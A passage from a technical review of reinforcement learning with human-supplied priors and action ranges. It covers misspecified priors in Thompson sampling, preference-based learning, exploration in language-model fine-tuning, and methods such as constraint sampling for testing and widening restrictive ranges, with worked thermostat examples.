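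Many agents have much less time to recover. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a news site that can recommend only a few articles before a visitor leaves. The paper considers an agent that meets many situations and whose prior differs from the true distribution of those situations. The largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give the same event is ε. If average rewards are between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling with the wrong prior earns at most 2H²ε less over H steps than with the right one.

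H is squared because a longer run gives a wrong prior more chances to change the agent's choices and leaves more reward to lose when it does. The probability that the wrong prior changes a run is at most about 2Hε, and a changed run can lose at most H. For a thermostat that runs for one day in each of many holiday lets, H is 24. If ε is 0.001, the loss is at most 1.2 points out of 24. If ε is 0.05, perhaps because 5% of guests prefer settings to which the prior gives no probability, the formula allows a loss of 58, which is more than the 24 points available. The guarantee is useful only when ε is below 1/(2H), or about 2% in this case.

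Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the formula is close to the best possible for worst-case priors. Their worst case has far more actions than steps, so a thermostat with ten settings may do much better. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per task, they had agents learn the prior from earlier tasks. An agent that learned both the actions' average values and how those values varied together eventually performed nearly as well as one given the true prior, not counting the reward it lost in 5,000 exploratory tasks. A thermostat company could use the same approach to learn from earlier customers how often the best setting lies outside the range they first gave.

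Worst-case results can make a wrong prior seem more dangerous than it usually is. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the loss per step may never vanish under the worst combination of environment and prior, particularly if the prior gives the best action too little chance of being best. But in simulations in *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026), regret grew more slowly than time with all four types of prior tested (Gaussian, t, exponential and beta). Heavy-tailed and skewed priors made early results more variable but did not change the long-run pattern. Changing a prior's shape is a milder test than making it confident about the wrong values, so these simulations are only weak evidence that an agent will recover from a badly chosen range.

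### When every candidate is wrong

Every model the agent considers can also be wrong in some way. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) analyzed Thompson sampling in this case, with two actions and two models, in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*. When the models recommend different actions, the outcome depends on which model better predicts the results of each action.

In the heating example, 20 °C is worth 0.6 and 22 °C is worth 0.8. Suppose the agent chooses between a "cool" model, which recommends 20 °C, and a "warm" model, which recommends 22 °C. Neither model is exactly right in either of these two cases:

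| Case | Cool model's values for 20 and 22 °C | Warm model's values for 20 and 22 °C | Model favoured by results at 20 °C | Model favoured by results at 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | 0.65 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.70 | Cool | Warm |
| Self-defeating | 0.90 and 0.75 | 0.50 and 0.95 | Warm | Cool |

In the self-confirming case, using 20 °C produces evidence for the model that recommends 20 °C. Early chance results determine which model the agent settles on, so it may stay at 20 °C permanently. In the self-defeating case, each setting produces evidence against the model that recommends it, so the agent switches between the settings forever. In both cases, the agent can lose reward at a constant average rate for as long as it runs. If one model predicts better at both settings, the agent settles on that model, which is harmless if the model recommends the right setting.

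When there are many candidate models, Dai and colleagues expect endless switching to be rarer and settling on one or a few models to be more common. The beta prior for 22 °C avoids both problems in this simple example because it gives some probability to every value between 0 and 1 and treats each setting separately. Richer models that predict comfort from the weather, the time of day and the building have to leave some possibilities out.

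### How far to trust the person

The right weight for a prior depends on how much the person knows. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, put this into a formula for comparisons. Their agent starts with a stored set of pairs of attempts, in each of which a rater has picked the better one. Two numbers describe the rater's competence:

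- **Deliberateness**, written β, measures how reliably the rater picks the attempt that they themselves consider better. If one attempt scores 0.5 higher in the rater's opinion, the rater picks it 50% of the time when β is 0, 62% when β is 1 and 99% when β is 10.
- **Knowledge**, written λ, measures how close the rater's opinion is to the truth. The rater's estimate of each reward parameter has a typical error of 1/λ, so the error is about 1 when λ is 1 and 0.1 when λ is 10.

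More comparisons average out the careless choices of a rater with a low β, but not the consistent error of a rater with a low λ.

The algorithm, called PSPL, uses the stored comparisons and the rater's competence to form a prior over the rewards and over how actions change the environment. It then repeats these steps:

1. It draws two plausible versions of the rewards and the environment from its current beliefs.
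2. It works out the best policy for each version and runs both policies once.
3. The rater picks the better run, and the program updates its beliefs.

When the questions run out, the program returns the best policy for the version to which it assigns the highest probability. It therefore aims for a good final policy and does not count the reward lost along the way, although those losses matter to a householder who has to live through the experiments.

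The guarantee in Agnihotri and colleagues' paper limits how far the final policy falls short of the best one, on average over the prior. The limit is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of new comparisons, so quadrupling them halves it. It is also proportional to the square root of a term that is approximately e^(−N(1 − γ)³/4), where N is the number of stored comparisons and γ is a bound on how often the rater errs. With 100 stored comparisons, this term is about 0.04 if γ is 0.5 and about 0.00000001 if γ is 0.1. The published formula for γ appears to contain a sign error, because it makes a rater with less knowledge seem more accurate, while the experiments show the opposite.

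For simpler problems with a single choice of action, they also considered a shortlist that works somewhat like a range. It drops an action only if the action appears in the stored comparisons and never wins, so untested actions stay. If the best action wins 60% of its comparisons and appears in five of them, the chance that it loses all five and is dropped is 0.4⁵, or 1%. But if the rater wrongly dislikes it and picks it only 10% of the time, the chance of dropping it is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

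On two small standard problems, RiverSwim and MountainCar, regret fell when the rater was more deliberate or more knowledgeable, or when there were more stored comparisons. Even a mediocre rater was useful with enough comparisons. PSPL had lower regret than two earlier methods, although one of them could not use the stored data. Each result came from five runs with simulated raters. In the examples from Pick-a-Pic, a set of over 500,000 human choices between AI-generated images, PSPL's images scored higher on automatic quality measures than those from the earlier method that could use stored data.

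A designer rarely knows a rater's competence in advance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest estimating deliberateness from the data, for instance from how evenly the preferred and rejected actions are spread. Knowledge is much harder to estimate, because a rater's answers show what the rater thinks but not how far that is from the truth. When the researchers gave PSPL wrong values for deliberateness or knowledge, it performed worse but still beat the earlier methods. This result is reassuring for moderate errors, but it does not help a designer detect a rater who is consistently wrong.

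A related method avoids the question of competence by starting without stored preferences. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) estimate the reward from comparisons, add random noise that reflects the remaining uncertainty, and train a policy to maximize the noisy estimate. Their bound on regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights below a known size, so the designer still has to rule out some possible rewards.

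### A reference policy in language-model training

Developers of language models face a similar choice between staying close to familiar behaviour and looking for something better. Training usually starts from a reference policy, a model trained to imitate answers written by people. A reward model, trained on human comparisons, then scores new answers. The developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The strength of this penalty is also called β, but it is unrelated to a rater's deliberateness.

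A reference policy is relevant here because, like a prior, it gives some actions a much higher initial probability than others. It differs from a range stated by a user because nobody has marked its common answers as acceptable or its rare ones as unacceptable. A low probability may only mean that few people phrased an answer that way.

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, give the standard formula for the best policy under this penalty. The probability of each answer is proportional to

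(reference probability) × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward. Suppose one answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and a reward 1 point higher than all the others. When β is 1, its best probability is 0.001e/(0.001e + 0.999), or about 0.003. When β is 0.1, e becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the best probability is 0.96. An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero for any β.

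The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but evidence does not weaken the penalty. An agent with a prior becomes more confident in a good action with each successful trial. With β at 1, a language model given the exact value of every reward should still produce the better answer only 0.3% of the time, because its objective includes staying near the reference policy. In practice β is usually small; Li and Yan cite best values of around 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons.

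With a small β, the main difficulty is finding the answer. An answer with a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 samples. Until someone has compared it with another answer, the reward model's estimate of its value is only a guess. Sampling from the current model instead does not necessarily help. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, point out that a model that always gives the same answer would collect no new kinds of data, however many rounds it trained. They added a bonus for rarely seen answers and report better results on the Zephyr and Llama-3 models.

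### Li and Yan's lower bounds

Several recent methods explore optimistically, treating an answer's reward as possibly high when the data leave it uncertain. Li and Yan proved that this approach can still fail if the program has people compare the wrong answers.

Their first example is about VPO, a method that takes both answers in each comparison from the current policy. One of three possible answers is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0, and the reference policy gives each the same probability. VPO is optimistic about how much better its policy could be than a fixed "calibration" policy, which in this example usually gives the good answer. If the good answer does not appear in the first comparison, the most optimistic estimate is that it is worthless and at least one of the others is excellent. VPO then compares the two bad answers, which provides no information about the good one.

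There is at least a 16% chance that the policy stays at least half a point below the best possible score from the second round until round e^(R/β)/2, where R is the highest reward the program allows for. When R is 1, that is about round 11,000 for a β of 0.1 and about round 240 million for a β of 0.05. The reference policy treats all three answers alike, so it does not cause this failure by favouring a bad one.

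Comparing an answer from the current policy with one from the reference policy, as the methods XPO and SELM do in effect, does not always fix the problem. In Li and Yan's second example, the reference policy nearly always gives a bad answer, and two much better answers, one 2 points better than the other, have a probability of 1/κ each. Almost every comparison is between a good answer and the bad one, so the good answer wins and the program cannot tell which of the two good answers is better. If κ is 1,000 and the highest reward is 8, this can last for 1,000 rounds. The proven loss, at least 0.01 per round with a probability of at least 1 in 64, is smaller than in the first example.

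Their alternative compares an answer from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and measures optimism against the current policy instead of a fixed one. As training improves the policy, the program compares good answers with other good answers, which is where the remaining uncertainty matters. Its total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to

κ^β × T^((β + 1)/(β + 2))

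apart from factors that depend on the number of answers, the size of the rewards and the logarithm of T. With κ at 1,000 and β at 0.1, the first factor is only about 2, and regret grows roughly as T^0.52. The earlier methods have guarantees that grow slightly more slowly, as √T, but with multipliers that can be exponential in R/β. Li and Yan conjecture that avoiding the exponential multiplier always requires a slower rate.

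They proved this result for a single prompt with a fixed list of answers. The bound grows at least quadratically with the number of answers, and a language model can produce too many different texts for the bound to be directly useful.

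## Detecting and correcting a range that excludes better behaviour

An agent that stays inside a preference interval collects no evidence about what lies outside it, so its designer has to judge the interval from what happens inside. If the interval looks bad, the designer can test several candidate intervals against each other, widen the interval, or explore slightly beyond one limit at a time.

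### Signs of a bad range

| Sign | Failure it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Choices pile up at one end of the range | Excluded optimum just past that end | The end point is the best setting, or the program clips proposals |
| Rewards rise quickly, then level off | Either failure | The agent has found the best policy or stopped exploring |
| The person picks the same policy round after round | Blocked path | The person is satisfied or tired |
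| Results differ widely between random seeds | Blocked path | The task is hard to learn even without a range |

When the agent's choices cluster at one end of its range, the rewards near that end can help show whether better settings lie beyond it. If the heating agent earns 0.45 at 19 °C, 0.55 at 20 °C and 0.65 at 21 °C, the steady rise suggests that 22 °C is worth trying. Rewards of 0.50, 0.64 and 0.65 at the same temperatures suggest that the best setting is close to 21 °C. But a range can exclude the optimum even when choices don't cluster at one end. In the earlier break-even calculation, the agent settled on 20 °C, in the middle of its range, although 22 °C was better.

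A plateau means little without a comparison. Zeng's limited search on HalfCheetah could look successful until the unrestricted baseline overtook it.

Differences between seeds can help distinguish the two failures. If the range excludes the optimum, every run stays below the same ceiling, so five runs might finish at 0.59, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.61. If the range only blocks the path to the optimum, some runs may still get through, and the five might finish at 0.58, 0.60, 0.60, 0.79 and 0.80. In Zeng's tests, the limits made the population's average score vary more between seeds on HalfCheetah, where the search often got stuck, but less in mountain car. Those comparisons used only three seeds.

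A more direct test is to let the agent train outside the range for a while, then restore the range and continue training. If the agent now does better inside the range than it did before, the range was keeping it from reaching better behaviour that the range allows. If it found something better outside but does no better inside, the range excludes the optimum. If neither happens, the range may be harmless, or the agent may not have trained outside it for long enough.

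The timing of such a test affects how much reward the agent loses. Reboul and colleagues, whose agents discover by trial which actions are forbidden, describe a problem in which the agent can test an action at the start of an episode or at the end of a safe route. If an episode lasts 24 steps, an agent that tries a forbidden action at the start loses all 24 points. Testing at the end of the safe route gives the same information, and the agent loses one or two points. But an agent that is optimistic about untried actions always tests at the start, because any of them might earn the full 24 and the safe route earns at most 23. A heating agent could limit its losses in the same way by testing an unfamiliar setting in the last hour before the occupants go out.

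### Letting candidate ranges compete

A designer who is unsure about a range can supply several and let the results decide. The fullest early test of this idea came in 2022 from Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, in *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*. Their candidates are restrictions, rules that list the allowed actions in each state, so a range of thermostat settings would qualify. The program creates one learner for each restriction, usually adds an unrestricted learner, and repeats these steps:

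1. It adds a bonus to each learner's average return so far and picks the learner with the highest total. The bonus is c√(log t)/√n, where t is the number of episodes so far and n is the number that this learner has run.
2. The chosen learner acts for one episode, within its own restriction.
3. Every learner trains on the new data, leaving out any actions that its own restriction forbids.
4. The program removes the learner that has just run if it has settled, another learner has a higher average return, and a less restricted learner is still active.

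A learner counts as settled when its value estimates have changed by no more than a small threshold in each of its last 20 or so episodes. Mu and colleagues scaled returns to between 0 and 1 and set c to 1.

With three heating ranges and one episode per day, the totals after 100 days might look like this:

| Range | Days used | Average return | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 to 21 °C | 60 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
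| 18 to 22 °C | 30 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.01 |
| 16 to 25 °C (unrestricted) | 10 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 1.13 |

The program picks the unrestricted learner next because it has had the fewest turns. If the learner for 19 to 21 °C has settled, the program can remove it after its next turn. This doesn't permanently rule out any policy, because the range of 18 to 22 °C allows every policy that the narrower range did. The program always keeps the unrestricted learner, because no other learner is less restricted.

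This protects against a range that excludes the best behaviour, and the shared data may also help when the range blocks the path to that behaviour. When a learner with a wider range reaches an unfamiliar situation, a narrower one can learn from any action taken there that its own range allows. However, the unrestricted learner ignores the person's limits for whole episodes. If some of those limits must never be broken, the designer should replace the unrestricted learner with one that has the widest range the person will tolerate.

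### What the theorem guarantees

Mu and colleagues proved that, as the number of episodes grows without limit, at least one learner whose restriction allows the best policy runs more often than every learner whose restriction forbids it. "Best" means the best policy that any of the learners ends up with. The proof assumes that every learner eventually settles, and that all learners allowed to use the best policy reach its level of performance. The second assumption fails if a blocked path keeps one of them from reaching that level.

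The theorem also requires a bonus that shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, but the bonus in the experiments shrinks at exactly that rate. The theorem does not establish how long the program will take to favour a good restriction.

*Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a longer version of the paper, bounds the reward lost by choosing among restrictions when the base algorithm has its own guarantee. Over h episodes, the total loss grows roughly as h^0.525, so a hundred times as many episodes raise it about elevenfold. An unrestricted learner's loss grows only as the logarithm of h. In this worst-case analysis, trying out ranges eventually loses more reward than learning without them, so any benefit comes early.

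### Results in four simulators

Mu and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

- **Film recommendation.** The agent recommends one of five genres at a time, in a simulator fitted to 100,000 real ratings. The restrictions require variety, such as at least three different genres in the last five films.
- **Tutoring.** The agent chooses among 51 problems for a simulated student, modelled on data from 3,274 real students. Each restriction is a map of prerequisites, and the agent may set a problem only when the student has mastered everything it depends on.
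- **HIV treatment.** The agent chooses among four treatment actions for a simulated patient. The restrictions come from the best treatment plans for three other patient groups and allow either the top action or the top two.
- **Lunar lander.** The agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. The restrictions allow only the actions that one or two simulated pilots of varying skill would take.

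The table shows the average number of episodes each method needed to reach 90% of the highest return observed. SSBAS is an earlier method that also selects learners by adding a bonus, but never removes a learner.

| Task | Random seeds | Constraint sampling | SSBAS | Unrestricted | Best restriction, known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendation | 200 | 1,408 | 1,402 | 2,160 | 0 |
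| Tutoring | 20 | 790 | 2,410 | 16,000 | 360 |
| HIV treatment | 20 | 288 | 7,875 | 1,600 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | 40 | 580 | 3,011 | 1,600 | 201 |

Unrestricted learning needed 1.5 times as many episodes as constraint sampling for films, more than 20 times as many for tutoring, 5.5 times for HIV treatment and 2.7 times for the lander. A learner confined to the tightest tutoring restriction improved quickly, then levelled off far below the best return, which shows why the designer should not rely on a single range.

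Removing weak learners was essential on HIV treatment and the lander, where SSBAS, which keeps every candidate range, was slower than unrestricted learning. The bonus explains much of this slowdown. If 13 learners shared 14,400 episodes equally, each would still have a bonus of about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large to separate ranges whose returns differ by a few hundredths. In film recommendation, the best restriction gave 97% of the highest return from the start, but constraint sampling needed about 14,400 episodes to reach that level.

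The number of candidates matters too. The method learned faster with five restrictions than with the original 13 when the five included the best one, but performed worse when they left it out. A short list therefore helps only if the person supplying it is reasonably well informed.

Part of the advantage in tutoring and HIV treatment may come from different exploration schedules rather than the restrictions. According to the 2021 version's appendix, the share of random actions fell much more slowly for the unrestricted learner. If it started at 100% in the tutoring task, it would take about 230,000 training updates to fall to 10%, compared with 2,300 for a restricted learner. In HIV treatment, the figures would be about 23,000 and 230. This hundredfold difference makes it hard to know how much the restrictions themselves contributed, even though a larger choice of actions calls for more exploration.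 The appendix lists no such difference for the other two tasks, where the speed-ups were smaller.

No person supplied a range in any of these tests. The researchers wrote the variety rules, and programs produced the prerequisite maps, treatment plans and pilots.

### Why the method did well on HIV treatment

Mu and colleagues write that every restriction in the HIV task was suboptimal and that the unrestricted option was best. This is consistent with the early success, because a treatment plan that falls short of the best can still be far better than random treatment. An agent can use such a plan to earn good returns at once, share the resulting data with the unrestricted learner, and drop the plan when it finds a better one. It can also reach 90% of the best return without the best policy.

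Figures in the 2021 version's appendix complicate this account, because they show that the best HIV restriction gave at least 97% of the highest return from the first episode. Either "suboptimal" meant at most 3% below the highest return, or the figures and the description refer to different versions of the task. The appendix also describes a separate HIV task, built so that every restriction would be worse than having no restriction. The method reportedly removed the restrictions quickly and performed well on this task, but the appendix gives no episode counts.

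The 5.5-fold speed-up is therefore better evidence that the method can find a good range among several than that it can recover when all of them are bad. The estimate is also imprecise (±2.4).

### Newer ways to choose between learners

Selecting by average return is less reliable while the learners are still improving. The usual theory of such bonuses assumes that each option has a fixed average reward, but *ORSO* (2024), which applies a related approach to choosing reward functions, points out that every turn changes the learner. A learner with a narrow range may lead at first and then stop improving, while one with a wide range starts badly and ends up better. If the program already relies on the narrow learner by then, it may rarely give the wide one a turn.

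Afshar and Pacchiano (2025) observed this problem in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* when choosing among five step sizes, which control how much a learner changes with each update. They compared six ways of selecting a learner on three simulated control tasks, with three seeds each. A standard bonus method performed best early but levelled off because it relied too heavily on the step size that was best at the start.

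A method called D³RB did better. It gives each learner a number d, an estimate of how quickly its losses build up, and always runs the learner with the smallest d√n, where n is the number of turns that learner has had. If a learner's average reward is clearly too low compared with another's, the program doubles its d. A learner with a d of 2 then gets a quarter as many turns as one with a d of 1, or 20% of the total if there are only two. Because it still gets some turns, the program can detect if it improves late in training.

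Because of this caution, D³RB gives many turns to weaker learners. When Afshar and Pacchiano used it to choose among three neural networks on four Atari video games, the best network received only 41 to 58% of the turns. The combined agent still performed about as well as the best network trained alone. The guaranteed upper limit on D³RB's total loss also rises roughly in proportion to the number of learners, which is another reason to keep the list of ranges short.

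They also used the method to combine several copies of one learner that differed only in their random seeds. If a blocked path has a 30% chance of trapping each copy independently, the chance that it traps all four copies is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But extra copies don't help if the range excludes the optimum, because every copy has the same upper limit.

Afshar and Pacchiano did not test ranges given by people. D³RB could choose among such ranges in the same way, but it has no rule for removing a settled learner, a step that Mu and colleagues found very useful. It also does not use the fact that a wide range contains every policy in a narrower one.

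### Widening the range

A simpler remedy is to start with one range and widen it. Stappert and colleagues allow actions within a distance M of a suggested action, so a designer can widen the range by raising M. If the suggestion is 50 items, raising M from 10 to 20 changes the range from 40–60 to 30–70. They also describe combining two masks so that the agent may take only actions that both allow. A designer could then widen a preferred heating range while a second mask keeps every setting between 17 and 23 °C.

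The widening can follow a schedule. In Zhao and colleagues' CAMEL, the limits disappear after a fifth of the training. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model chooses which actions suit the current goal, and random draws relax the resulting mask by an amount that changes over three phases of training. The paper's stated reason is that following the guidance strictly isn't always best, particularly when the language model hasn't been trained specifically for the task.

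A timetable for widening the range is easy to set up, but it doesn't adjust to how well the range is working. Zeng's untested proposal to relax the limits when progress stalls would leave the range alone while the agent is still improving. But progress also stalls when the agent has found the best policy, so some of the widening would be unnecessary.

In the heating example, widening the range unnecessarily loses little reward. Suppose the agent has settled on 20 °C, which earns 0.6 points an hour, and the program adds 18 and 22 °C and tries each 20 times. If both earn 0.2, the test loses 40 × 0.4 = 16 points. If 22 °C earns 0.8 instead, the test loses only 4 points overall, and the agent then gains an extra 0.2 every hour. With 1,000 hours left, about six weeks, it finishes 188 points ahead. The test therefore raises expected reward if the chance that 22 °C earns 0.8 exceeds 16/(16 + 188),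 or about 8%. With 100 hours left, the chance would have to exceed two-thirds.

A rule that widens the range in small steps can still fail to readmit a useful behaviour. In the earlier made-up example of a running robot, the favourite scored −19 for effort, and the limits excluded a clumsy runner that scored −25 but might have improved. Zeng's slack is δ√|z|, so readmitting the clumsy runner would take a δ of about 1.4. Doubling δ from 0.1 to 0.2 would only move the limit from −19.4 to −19.9. Such a rule would have to continue for many rounds without any visible benefit.

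A widened range also exposes the person to behaviour they did not ask for. If the agent is learning in a real house, the program should get the person's approval before widening the range, or the person should set the outer limits in advance.

### Searching just past a limit

C-MoSH, the part of Chen and colleagues' Active-C-MoSH method that looks beyond the stated bounds, slightly relaxes the hard limit on one goal, keeps the bounds on all the others, and searches for options that might improve one of those other goals. For example, it might raise the limit on bladder dose from 601 to 610 cGy and look for a plan with better tumour coverage. The clinician can then reconsider the limit if the extra dose would allow much better coverage, and has more reason to keep it if the difference would be small.

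Because each plan takes time to compute, the program first estimates which ones are worth checking. It uses expected improvement, the average of

max(f(x) − f(x*), 0)

where f(x) is the uncertain score of a new option and f(x*) is the best score so far. Suppose the best plan has 96% coverage. A new plan with a predicted coverage of 95% and a standard deviation of 2 points has an expected improvement of about 0.4 points. One with a predicted 94% and a standard deviation of half a point has almost none. The formula therefore favours options that are uncertain enough to be surprisingly good.

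In the magazine-cover study, Chen and colleagues compared the full method with a version that lacked this search. They measured confidence as the round in which a good picture was first offered divided by the round in which the person stopped. The average was 0.80 with the search and 0.62 without it (p = 0.04). By their fourth attempt with the full method, people averaged 0.82, significantly higher than with the other kinds of feedback, although the people using those had not had the same practice.

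This measure reflects how promptly people stop after finding a good picture, not how quickly they find one or whether a better picture lay outside their bounds. Someone who finds a good picture in round 1 and stops in round 2 scores 0.5, while someone who finds one only in round 10 and stops at once scores 1. Searching past the limits might make people more confident in a range that is still wrong.

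The search also relaxes only one limit at a time, so it would miss a plan that needs slightly more radiation to both the bladder and the bowel. In reinforcement learning, a new policy just outside a limit could look poor only because it needs more training. C-MoSH is therefore better suited to finding an excluded optimum close to the range than to reaching better behaviour when the range blocks the path to it.

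### What a fair test needs

To find out whether a range helps, an experimenter should compare at least four versions of the same agent:

- **The unrestricted baseline.** It needs exploration settings tuned as carefully as those of the restricted agent. Otherwise, the comparison may mostly reflect a poor choice of settings, as it may have in the tutoring task.
- **The best range, known in advance.** This shows the cost of not knowing which range is right. In tutoring, constraint sampling took 790 episodes to reach 90% of the best return, and the best restriction alone took 360.
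- **The range under test**, with whatever method the designer has chosen for correcting it.
- **A deliberately wrong range.** Ideally there would be two, one that excludes the best policy and one that contains it but blocks the path to it, because a remedy may work for only one of these.

The test is more likely to detect a trap when it uses more seeds. If a range traps 30% of runs, the chance that the test misses it is 34% with three seeds, 17% with five, 3% with ten, and below 0.1% with 20.

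Averages can hide trapped runs as well. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, ran each test ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. This makes the average more stable, but two trapped runs out of ten would barely affect it. A test of ranges should report the number of trapped runs separately.

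The results should also cover both early and final performance. On the lunar lander, constraint sampling reached 90% of the best return 2.7 times as fast as unrestricted learning, but reached 97% only 1.6 times as fast. Stopping the test at 90% would have overstated the benefit for an agent that will run for years, and reporting only the final return would have missed the early speedup, which matters for an agent with little time to learn.

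Most tests use simulated users because people are too slow for the hundreds of runs needed. Lee and colleagues accept this but argue that a perfect simulated user is unrealistic, so theirs can have one flaw at a time. For example, one picks the wrong clip 10% of the time, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning. Two leading algorithms did fairly well when the answers were correct but often did poorly when some were wrong.

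An experimenter could simulate users who make similar mistakes when stating a range. One user might give a range that is two degrees too low, and another might give a range that is half as wide as it should be. A third might copy the numbers already on the slider, and a fourth might never revise the range. Testing each mistake separately would show which ones a method can correct.

The final tests still need real users, because the experimenter chooses a simulated user's true preferences. Each person could state a range, use the agent for a while, and then try the best policy from inside the range and the best one from outside it, without knowing which is which. If most people choose the policy from outside, their ranges were wrong. If they prefer the one from inside even though it earned less reward, the reward function was missing something they cared about.
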